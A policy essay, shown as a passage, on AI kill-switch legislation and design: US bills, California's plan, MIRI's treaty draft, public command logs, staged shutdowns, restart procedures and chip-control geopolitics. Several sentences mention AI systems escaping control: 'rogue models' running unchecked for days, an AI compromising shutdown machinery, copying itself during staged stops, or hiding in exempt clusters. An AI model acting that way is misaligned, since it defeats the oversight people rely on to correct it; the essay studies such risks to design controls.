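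Deciding how much to pay is harder. In the earlier example, B lost $100 million of profit during the week of the shutdown and at least $156 million afterwards. If the fund covered only that week's loss, B would recover less than 40 per cent of the total. Later losses are much harder to measure, so a reasonable compromise is to add a fixed percentage for them.

### Which abuses the bill would stop

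| Abuse | Effect of the July draft |
|---|---|
| Shutting down a company over a danger that has not yet caused an incident | Largely prevents it, because an incident must have occurred |
| A secret shutdown | Makes it difficult, because the company must notify users where practicable and the Secretary must report to Congress |
| Permanently destroying a model | Makes it difficult, because the company must preserve the weights |
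| Using a trivial incident as a pretext | Offers little protection, because loss of control has no minimum harm |
| Singling out one of several companies with the same fault | Offers no protection, because no rule requires equal treatment |
| Acting on a competitor's exaggerated report | Offers no protection beyond general law on false statements |
| Leaving an order in force after the danger has passed | Leaves the company to rely on the courts |

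The bill is therefore better at preventing invented emergencies than unfair responses to real ones. The June order followed a real report, which suggests that unfair responses are the more likely abuse.

On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he will be better placed to revive the bill if it does not pass this year.

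### Rival bills and California's plan

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require developers to build a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. In September he asked the Senate to pass the bill without the usual debate. Any senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the subject, but Kennedy refused because that would delay the bill. Leaving the decision to developers removes the risk of an abusive government order, but it does nothing about a company that keeps a dangerous model running because stopping would cost it money.

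The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it would not require a prior incident, and it could apply to a model still in training. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was released in outline on 19 November and would allow emergency orders against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a compliance blog post, objects that such phrases require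 a judgement but don't identify what evidence would satisfy them.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to make recommendations on such a switch by 16 November, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The order required a study of whether a switch would be feasible and effective but did not require anyone to install one, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

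According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agencies recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies have independently verified procedures for carrying one out. The state could use this power when a company refused to contain its own system. UA.News, citing Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before a judge reviewed it, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. After every order, the state's emergency services office would investigate and publish updated guidance based on its findings. The recommendations will not be binding unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes a law.

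The California proposal is better than the federal bill on proof, scope and expiry. But if Congress and California both legislate, a company in San Francisco could receive orders from Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and the state, each applying a different test. The company could satisfy all three by obeying the strictest, so in practice the authority most willing to shut models down would decide.

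*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published by Lawfare, argues that the American proposals leave dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The criticism about who would use it is fair to the proposals as a whole, but not to Lieu's bill, which names the official in charge. The criticism about what it would shut off is partly right, because the bill lists possible actions but the word "may" leaves the Secretary free to order others. The criticism about when a shutdown would be justified is the most serious, because the definition of loss of control is vague.

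### MIRI's draft international agreement

National rules depend on courts to enforce them, and a global switch would have no equivalent court. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most mental tasks. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would move their larger clusters to declared sites, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

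The draft separates the technical staff, who gather evidence, from the council of states that oversees them. A member that suspects another first asks it for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the suspicious member can take the matter to the council and seek a challenge inspection. As a last resort, members may take what the draft calls protective actions, which can include sabotage and destroying hardware.

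The early steps protect an innocent state reasonably well, since its accuser has to show some evidence, which inspectors can then check. The last step protects it much less, because a state with a strong military could decide that an inspection had failed and act on its own judgement, while a weaker state could not do the same in return. Inspections also reveal secrets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Inspectors of AI facilities could learn about a competitor's chips and training methods, so the agreement would need strict limits on what they may record and whom they may tell.

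### Nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot shut down a reactor, which probably makes states more willing to admit its inspectors.

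The IAEA process is slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Procedure caused only part of the delay, since diplomats spent some of those four years negotiating. Still, a company could finish many training runs in that time, so the IAEA is a poor model for issuing emergency orders, though it is a good one for collecting evidence about AI.

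The Security Council can act faster, but a decision needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, which 11 members had supported. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. If a shutdown authority used the same rule, the states most likely to train a dangerous model could veto any action against them.

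Designers can weaken a veto by choosing what happens when members disagree. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN's old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism in August 2025, a vote to extend the relief failed, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that the method doesn't prevent disputes over whether a country was entitled to use it.

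A shutdown order should lapse unless the authority votes to continue it, so that the default favours the owner. Continuing it should require a majority of the states not involved in the case, and no state should have a veto. With a veto, a government could have the chips turned back on to free a dangerous system that it secretly controls.

### ICANN's refusal

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN, which manages the internet's root key, to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru. It also asked ICANN to shut down the Russian copies of the root servers, the machines at the top of the domain name system. Ukraine argued that Russia was using the internet to spread propaganda and attack Ukrainian networks.

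ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He replied that ICANN existed to keep the internet working, that it had no power to impose sanctions and that globally agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own. Removing them would also have disrupted email and websites for millions of Russians, including opponents of the war, and every other government would have learned that its domain depended on ICANN's opinion of it.

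The refusal is encouraging because a request from a country under attack, with widespread sympathy, is about as hard to refuse as any. Marby could point to rules that existed before the war. A shutdown authority should have the same protection. Its mandate should exclude war, sanctions and trade disputes, so that its staff can reject requests arising from them without debating who is right.

The comparison is limited because ICANN could refuse on the grounds that the request fell outside its purpose. A shutdown authority exists to shut things down, so it would have to explain why a particular case did not qualify. The United States government also did not order ICANN, an American organisation, to comply, so it is unknown how ICANN would have responded to its own government.

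### Speed and due process

Supporters of quick orders argue that a court hearing could last longer than the emergency. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) points out that OpenAI's rogue models operated unchecked on the internet for four days in July. If a petition had automatically suspended a shutdown order for the five days the bill allows for an answer, the models could have finished before the order took effect. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* adds that a regulator might need to stop several companies at once. It also says that a developer who notices a fault in another company's system could now take days to reach someone who can act.

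Opponents such as Thierer reply that a shutdown power designed for speed will mostly be used for other purposes. In the July case, OpenAI first had to discover what its agents were doing, and no shutdown power would speed up that discovery. Thierer also told Reason that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and do no more. A shutdown of a few days can also do most of its commercial damage before any judge rules.

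Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the process. The case for speed supports letting an order take effect before a hearing, but not withholding the evidence from the company, having the official who gave the order review it, or counting his silence as a refusal. A rulebook could let a narrow order take effect at once, give the company the evidence within 24 hours, and require an independent panel to rule within 72 hours. The order would lapse unless the panel confirmed it by then. At B's rate of sales, an abusive order would cost B about $86 million before review, compared with $200 million under the bill.

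A panel facing several emergencies at once might miss its deadline, which would automatically release a dangerous system, so it should be able to grant one short extension, with written reasons. Someone who thinks an AI system could copy itself beyond recall in an afternoon would still consider any automatic release reckless. But the authority can stop an ordinary model on known machines again within minutes, so releasing one by mistake is much less risky. For these models, the shutdown should end if the panel doesn't decide in time.

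## Detecting misuse, limiting the damage and restoring service

A rule that ends a shutdown after 72 hours helps a company only if the company knows that someone has ordered one. Engineers in the data centre may at first be unable to tell whether the chips stopped because of a stolen key, a genuine emergency order or a faulty firmware update.

### Telling an order from a fault

Operators need every chip to record whether it stopped because of a signed order, an expired licence, a power failure or an error. A small separate processor should keep this record and the full text of any order, so engineers can read them while the main chip is off.

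Outsiders need a public list of commands and a way to count stopped chips without relying on the authority or the owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confirming that a data centre is off by measuring its power draw, accounting for on-site generators, and perhaps by thermal imaging. The same measurements could reveal an unannounced shutdown or a failed one, though they could easily miss mild throttling. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might compromise the computers that carry out a shutdown order, so a message confirming the shutdown is not enough proof.

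| What the records show | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stopped, but no log contains an order | Fault, bad update, or attack through a management network | Check the firmware and see which other chips stopped at the same moment |
| A signed order with no incident report behind it | Stolen keys, or officials who skipped the procedure | Ask each keyholder through a separate channel whether it signed |
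| A complete order whose evidence a second laboratory cannot reproduce | Honest mistake or pretext | Run the same test on comparable systems |
| Licence requests that nobody answers | Backlog, network failure or disguised refusal | Compare the delays at other companies |

### Public command logs

Websites already use public logs to expose misuse of signing keys. A browser checks a site's identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The break-in led engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, a system in which independent organisations run public logs of certificates.

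Operators can add entries to these logs but cannot secretly change or delete existing ones. The log's software calculates a hash of each entry, a short string of digits that changes if anything in the entry changes. It then hashes those strings in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string remains, called the root. Altering an old entry would change the root, which would no longer match the one the log operator had already signed. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

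Chrome and Safari enforce Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, by requiring signed receipts from at least two logs for each certificate. *RFC 9162*, which specifies a newer version, calls for all such software to eventually refuse certificates that do not appear in a log. Chips could likewise refuse any stop order that does not appear in a log, which would prevent a secret shutdown through the normal command path.

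When a log issues a receipt for a certificate, it only promises to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. If kill switch orders were logged with the same delay, an order could stop a company's chips for a day before anyone else saw it. Chips should therefore require proof that the order is already in the log. This gives an attacker another way to block a genuine order, by disabling the logs. If a chip accepts proof from any two of five logs, the attacker has to disable four.

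A dishonest log operator can also show different versions of the log to different people, as IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the standard, acknowledges. A government could show the chips a log containing its order and show everyone else a log without it. Observers in several countries should exchange the signed roots they receive, because two different roots for the same log at the same length would prove that the operator had lied. The chip should accept a root only if some of those observers have signed it too.

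Some orders contain details that would help an attacker or reveal where a company keeps its chips. The authority could publish a hash of such an order immediately, give the full text to the company and the review panel, and publish the text later. Anyone could then check the published text against the hash.

### Certificates that nobody noticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the American company Cloudflare. Fina recorded the certificates in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs one of those logs and sells a monitoring service, did not notice them for about 18 months. Cloudflare responded on 3 September 2025, after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described several of them on a public mailing list. Cloudflare's staff had already mishandled two private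 reports.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company missed the certificates: its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, the company did not filter alerts well enough, and the resulting volume had led it to leave alerts off for some of its domains. Fina, which issued the certificates, said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Their discovery also involved luck, because most of the software that looks up names through 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to appear in a log, so a malicious issuer could have kept them out of it.

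A kill switch needs chips that enforce logging and someone responsible for watching the logs. Stop orders should be easier to watch than certificates, because a well-run authority would issue few stop orders and every entry could trigger an alert.

Expiring licences are harder to monitor. In the earlier example, the authority signed 200 million licences a day, so the log would have to combine each day's batch under one root. Refusing a renewal also produces no command to log. Companies should therefore post their own renewal requests, and the authority should have to respond within a day by posting either an approval or a signed refusal with reasons. Everyone could then see when a response was overdue.

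Outsiders can use these entries to look for selective treatment. If five companies each owned a fifth of the chips and delays struck at random, the chance of ten separate delays all hitting one particular company would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Outsiders could conclude from such a pattern that the delays were not random, but not that anyone intended them, since a software error in reading that company's requests could have the same effect. The authority should also log the credible reports it did not act on, so that outsiders can see whether it issued a stop order against one company but spared another with the same fault.

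Petrie suggests that the security blocks on each chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of the computations they permitted. These records would help investigators establish when a chip stopped, but collecting them centrally would also reveal what every company was doing. Each chip's owner should therefore keep its records and give investigators only those from the period in question.

### Alarms for skipped steps

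Each step towards a shutdown should produce a signed record that includes a hash of the previous record. The incident report would come first, followed by the review of the evidence, the declarations of interest, the keyholders' signatures and the log entry. A monitoring computer could then detect a shutdown order with a missing step without judging whether the danger was real.

The alarm should reach every keyholder, the targeted company and the review panel at the same time. If it went only to the authority's duty officer, an intruder could suppress it by recruiting that one person. Chips should reject a large shutdown order that is missing a required step. For a small order, an alarm is probably enough, because honest staff may skip paperwork in a crisis and the panel can quickly release a few chips. People would learn to ignore the alarm if it were often false, so drills should measure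 how often false alarms occur.

### Investigation afterwards

The July U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to verify, through audits, operating data or inspections, that a company obeyed a shutdown order. The department would be auditing the results of its own decision, and the draft does not require an independent investigation of whether the order was justified.

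A better model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents but does not regulate airlines. Investigators of a shutdown should be able to examine the signing devices, interview keyholders and copy the logs before anyone overwrites them. They should investigate every stop order, not just those that lead to complaints, because a company that depends on the authority for its licences may be afraid to complain.

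### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled millions of Windows computers with one faulty update. Its Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks, using detection rules that CrowdStrike regularly updates. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of rule had 21 inputs, but the program that read the rules received only 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update made the program look for the missing value, which crashed the computers.

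The faulty CrowdStrike update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* says technicians had to visit each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file.

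CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of the company's Windows installations online had returned to more than 97 per cent of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The normal weekly variation was about 1 per cent. These figures include installations that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that technicians had repaired was probably lower.

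*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by scanning their internet services from outside. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. In one set of scans, about 58 per cent of the timed recoveries took less than six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than 48. The method can't establish whether staff had working alternatives or whether patients were harmed, and some disruptions may have had other causes.

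CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. It now releases such updates to progressively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each group, and lets customers choose where and when they receive them. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before continuing, the update would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

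### Stages and regions

Staged release would protect chips from faulty firmware in the same way, but stop orders need a different check. Engineers can spot a faulty update when chips crash unexpectedly, but a stop order is supposed to stop chips, so someone has to check at each stage that the right chips stopped, that the order appears in the logs and that enough keyholders still support it.

An order against 100,000 chips might stop 1,000 at once, another 9,000 after an hour and the remaining 90,000 after six hours. Each chip could calculate its own delay from its serial number and the order's text, so that an abuser could not avoid the stages by splitting the order into smaller ones. This would require each chip to have a clock that nobody could reset. Owners could not predict which chips would stop last, so they could not move their dangerous work to those chips.

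Disabling chips in stages helps a company that serves customers much more than one that is training a model, because losing the first 1,000 chips may stall the whole training run. It also gives the operator of a dangerous system warning and time to copy it elsewhere. The authority should therefore stage broad orders and firmware updates, but let a narrow emergency order take effect at once.

Limiting each shutdown order to one region contains mistakes as well as abuse. Chips in each region would accept only orders signed with that region's keys, so no single command could stop chips in two regions. Each region also needs separate staff and command servers, and firmware updates should reach one region at a time. The CrowdStrike update caused damage in dozens of countries because computers in all of them accepted the same file. But stopping an AI agent spread across four regions would take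 four orders, and a delay in one could let it survive.

### Hospitals, power grids and exemptions

The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security, when writing the rules for companies, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup system. The section on emergency orders does not repeat either requirement, so a hospital would have to rely on the general proportionality requirement.

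Permanent exemptions, such as one for hospital chips, would be easy to abuse. A company could rent a few chips to a hospital and label the whole data centre medical, or a government could classify its military AI as part of the power grid. Officials could also grant exemptions to companies they favour. A dangerous AI agent that could choose where to run would have good reason to break into an exempt cluster.

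Fallbacks are safer because they protect the hospital's work without protecting particular chips. A hospital could keep a second AI provider in another region, a simpler model on its own machines, or procedures that need no AI. If none of these is possible, the authority could exempt a few chips for a fixed term, allow them to run only named models and let inspectors check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, because cutting a building's power stops everything inside.

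Many organisations would not be ready to use a fallback. Security executives quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advise organisations to list which AI models their essential work depends on and to avoid relying on a single provider. They expect small companies to struggle most, because such companies are more likely to depend on the same few models.

### What a wrongful week costs

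If an abuser shut down 100,000 chips for a week, and each would otherwise rent for $2 an hour, the lost rental value would be 100,000 × 168 hours × $2 = $33.6 million. At prices posted in autumn 2026, $2 an hour is somewhat above the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 but far below the median for newer ones.

| Price used | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | 2.00 | $33.6 million |
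| Median for 2020–23 chips, including the H100 | 1.60 | $26.9 million |
| One market median for the H100 | 3.39 | $57.0 million |
| Median for chips released since 2024 | 5.45 | $91.6 million |
| Amazon's prepaid H100 rate | 5.97 | $100.3 million |

The medians for the two groups of chips come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Both groups mix very different products, including a consumer graphics card among the newest chips. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) cites the H100 median and gives a range of about $2 to $12. The Amazon rate comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). These are advertised prices, and a customer renting 100,000 chips would negotiate its own. Scarcity can also change prices quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in H100 rents in April 2026.

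Rental value leaves out most of the damage. Company B, from the earlier example, would lose $100 million of profit during the week and at least $156 million afterwards. If it also had to pay $33.6 million in rent for its idle chips, its total loss would be about $290 million, more than eight times the rental value. This total excludes the delay to its next model, any training work lost since the last saved copy, and its customers' losses.

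A slow restart adds to the cost. If the chips came back at a steady rate over five days, they would lose another 60 hours each on average, worth $12 million in total at $2 per chip-hour.

### Restarting the chips

Three keyholders or the review panel should be able to authorise a restart, and the data centre's operator should carry it out. The officials who ordered the shutdown can present evidence against restarting but should have no veto. If an intruder has stolen keys, nobody should accept a release order signed with them, because the intruder could use a false restart to free a dangerous system. The work should proceed in this order:

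1. Investigators copy the records on the chips and command servers, since restarting may erase them.
2. Engineers disconnect the chips from the command path and compare their firmware with a trusted copy that they keep offline. They do this before changing any keys, because malicious firmware could pretend to accept a new key while still obeying the old one.
3. Keyholders use the separate recovery keys to replace any key that an intruder may have copied. Engineers then send a harmless test command signed with the old key and confirm that the chips reject it.
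4. The operator restarts a few hundred chips and watches them for several hours before restarting the rest in larger groups.
5. Hospitals and emergency services get their computing back first, then power grids and cyber defence, then other customers. Large training runs come last.

A promise that someone has destroyed a stolen key does not rule out misuse. Fina told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the private keys for its unauthorised certificates, but Cloudflare could not verify this and kept looking for misuse.

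If the panel decides that an order was justified but too broad, the operator should restart everything except the suspect model. When several companies are waiting for the same technicians, the restart sequence can favour one of them. Suppose five companies each have 20,000 stopped chips and the technicians can restart 20,000 a day in total. If they serve one company at a time, the last will stay completely offline four days longer than the first. Restarting 4,000 chips a day for each company would avoid this.

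Restoring service could take days even with valid keys. A hundred thousand chips, with eight in each server, fill 12,500 servers. If technicians had to visit every server, as they did the crashed Windows machines, and spend 15 minutes on each, a team of 50 would need 62.5 hours of work per person. Chips therefore need a recovery program that still works when the main firmware fails.

Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance whenever a chip powers off. If 100,000 chips had 1,000 blocks each, they would need 100 million new licences before they could all compute again. An authority that could sign 200 million licences a day would need half a day for these chips alone. The operator also has to agree the pace of the restart with the electricity company, because a data centre of this size can draw more than 100 megawatts.

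### Drills

The AI Kill Switch Act has no rules on restarting models or practising shutdowns and restarts. ITPro cites a survey in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey came from Kiteworks, which sells security products and so had an interest in finding a gap.

A drill should stop and restart real chips, because a discussion would not reveal a firmware fault. It should also include a forged incident report, an unavailable keyholder, a stolen key and a failed log, without the keyholders being told which problem to expect. The organisers should record how long each step took, which chips stopped or kept running by mistake, when the company and outside monitors noticed, how much work was lost, and how many chips needed repair by hand.

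Small drills can miss rare faults. If 2 per cent of chips would fail to restart, a test of 100 random chips has a 13 per cent chance of finding none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). A test of 300 reduces that chance to about 0.2 per cent.

An abuser could disguise a real shutdown as a drill, so drill commands should use separate keys that work only on chips whose owners have agreed to take part. Those chips should restart automatically after an hour.

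## Whether rivals would accept the switch, and alternatives to a central one

A government that fears a kill switch can buy chips without one, and each such purchase reduces the switch's coverage. The states most likely to avoid it are the rivals whose chips the designers most wanted to cover.

### Why a state would stay outside

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because the power to disable chips would be a "single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable". Today most of that leverage would belong to the United States, whose companies design the most advanced chips.

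Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper on compute governance by Sastry and colleagues, has argued that built-in controls may deter even allies. An ally has less reason to expect a shutdown, but it may have built its economy and armed forces around American technology. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman gives the example of the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allies fly. Despite rumours, it has no secret kill switch, but it needs American maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, which Washington could withhold.

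Each departure also gives the remaining members a reason to leave, because their own chips could be stopped while a rival's kept running. According to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China has about 15 per cent. If China alone stayed out, the switch would still reach roughly 85 per cent of that performance, but a single large cluster outside it could be enough for a dangerous training run.

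### The Chip Security Act

An American bill that contains no kill switch has already raised many of these fears. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way to reveal whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would make the Commerce Department impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law. The department could choose software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a predictable audit.

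The option that is hardest to evade is a location check by signal, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer takes t milliseconds to arrive, the chip is therefore at most

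300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting its key or breaking the check some other way. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

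A location check cannot stop a chip, as its supporters at the CAIS Action Fund point out. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill also prohibited features that could disable chips without due process, and left throttling to a later study. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported that some policy experts feared tracking would lead to more intrusive controls.

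Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, has given them grounds for that fear. He originally planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae reports that he will try again next year, with a proposal requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. That would come close to a national licensing system for running chips.

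The industry objects that even tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

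In November the bill was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress had not passed it as of 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass at up to 65 per cent.

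### Telemetry becomes compulsory

Telemetry is the data a chip reports about its condition, such as temperature and workload. Sharma explains that firmware or a security policy can use this data to trigger a shutdown, though telemetry alone does not shut a chip down. He worries that export rules could require a manufacturer to switch off chips in another country's defence systems.

In August 2025, after China summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, the company defended monitoring software by saying that the user controls it. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero*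 (2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

Nvidia had a serious reason for the change, as American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The *Wall Street Journal* put the value of the chips at about $12 billion. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Fleet Intelligence is still a monitoring tool, but it went from optional to a condition of supply for some customers in less than a year. A foreign buyer could reasonably expect the same to happen to an optional off-switch.

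### China's turn to its own chips

China has already turned down chips that its companies could use. In December 2025 the White House approved sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. A lawyer quoted in tv3.lt's *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai* said that Chinese authorities had steered companies away from the chip since January. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong after Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

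We can't infer from this refusal how much China fears a kill switch, because nobody has shown that the H200 contains one. In UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET attributes the refusal to China's preference for developing its own chip industry. American conditions also made the sales difficult. Even so, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, and leading Chinese laboratories found access to more advanced ones abroad. The laboratories want the best hardware they can get, but the government wants to depend less on foreign chips, and a kill switch would give it another argument for doing so.

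Sources disagree about how soon China could do without foreign designs. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, estimates that copying the whole supply chain would probably take more than a decade. Ansari cites one study that finds China generations behind in some areas and another that finds its chips approaching parity with recent Western ones. He also describes a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation.

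Europe also wants independence but has fewer means to achieve it. Kellerman reports that the European Union committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but that forecasts put the share at 11.7 per cent.

Chips are scarce for now, so buyers will accept conditions that they would refuse if they had a choice. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia said its backlog of orders would make up the loss. A switch introduced during a shortage could seem widely accepted and then lose its members when supply improved.

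### Whether shared control removes the fear

Supporters of a global switch reply that no single state would control it. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, by Petrie and colleagues, argues that open designs that every party can audit could allow "genuinely multilateral control" of advanced AI.

A simple model can test the reply. A state gains by buying governed chips if their yearly advantage over the alternatives, V, exceeds the expected cost of a hostile shutdown, which is its yearly probability, q, times the damage, L. If V is $20 billion and L is $500 billion, the state should buy only if q is below 4 per cent. If one foreign government held the switch and had a 10 per cent chance of misusing it, the expected cost would be $50 billion and the state should not buy. In the earlier example, where the switch required five of seven keys and three of the holders were in one alliance, the chance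 was 0.52 per cent. That lowers the expected cost to $2.6 billion, so the state should buy.

Shared control can therefore persuade a country that mainly fears a trade dispute or one hostile leader, but it is much less persuasive to a country planning for war. In a war, the other keyholders might all side against it, and the damage from losing military computing could be far greater than $500 billion. The country would need a veto to feel safe, but a veto would also let it block the shutdown of any dangerous system it was running itself. It would probably use governed chips for its civilian economy and keep ungoverned ones for its armed forces and intelligence services, whose AI projects are the hardest for outsiders to check.

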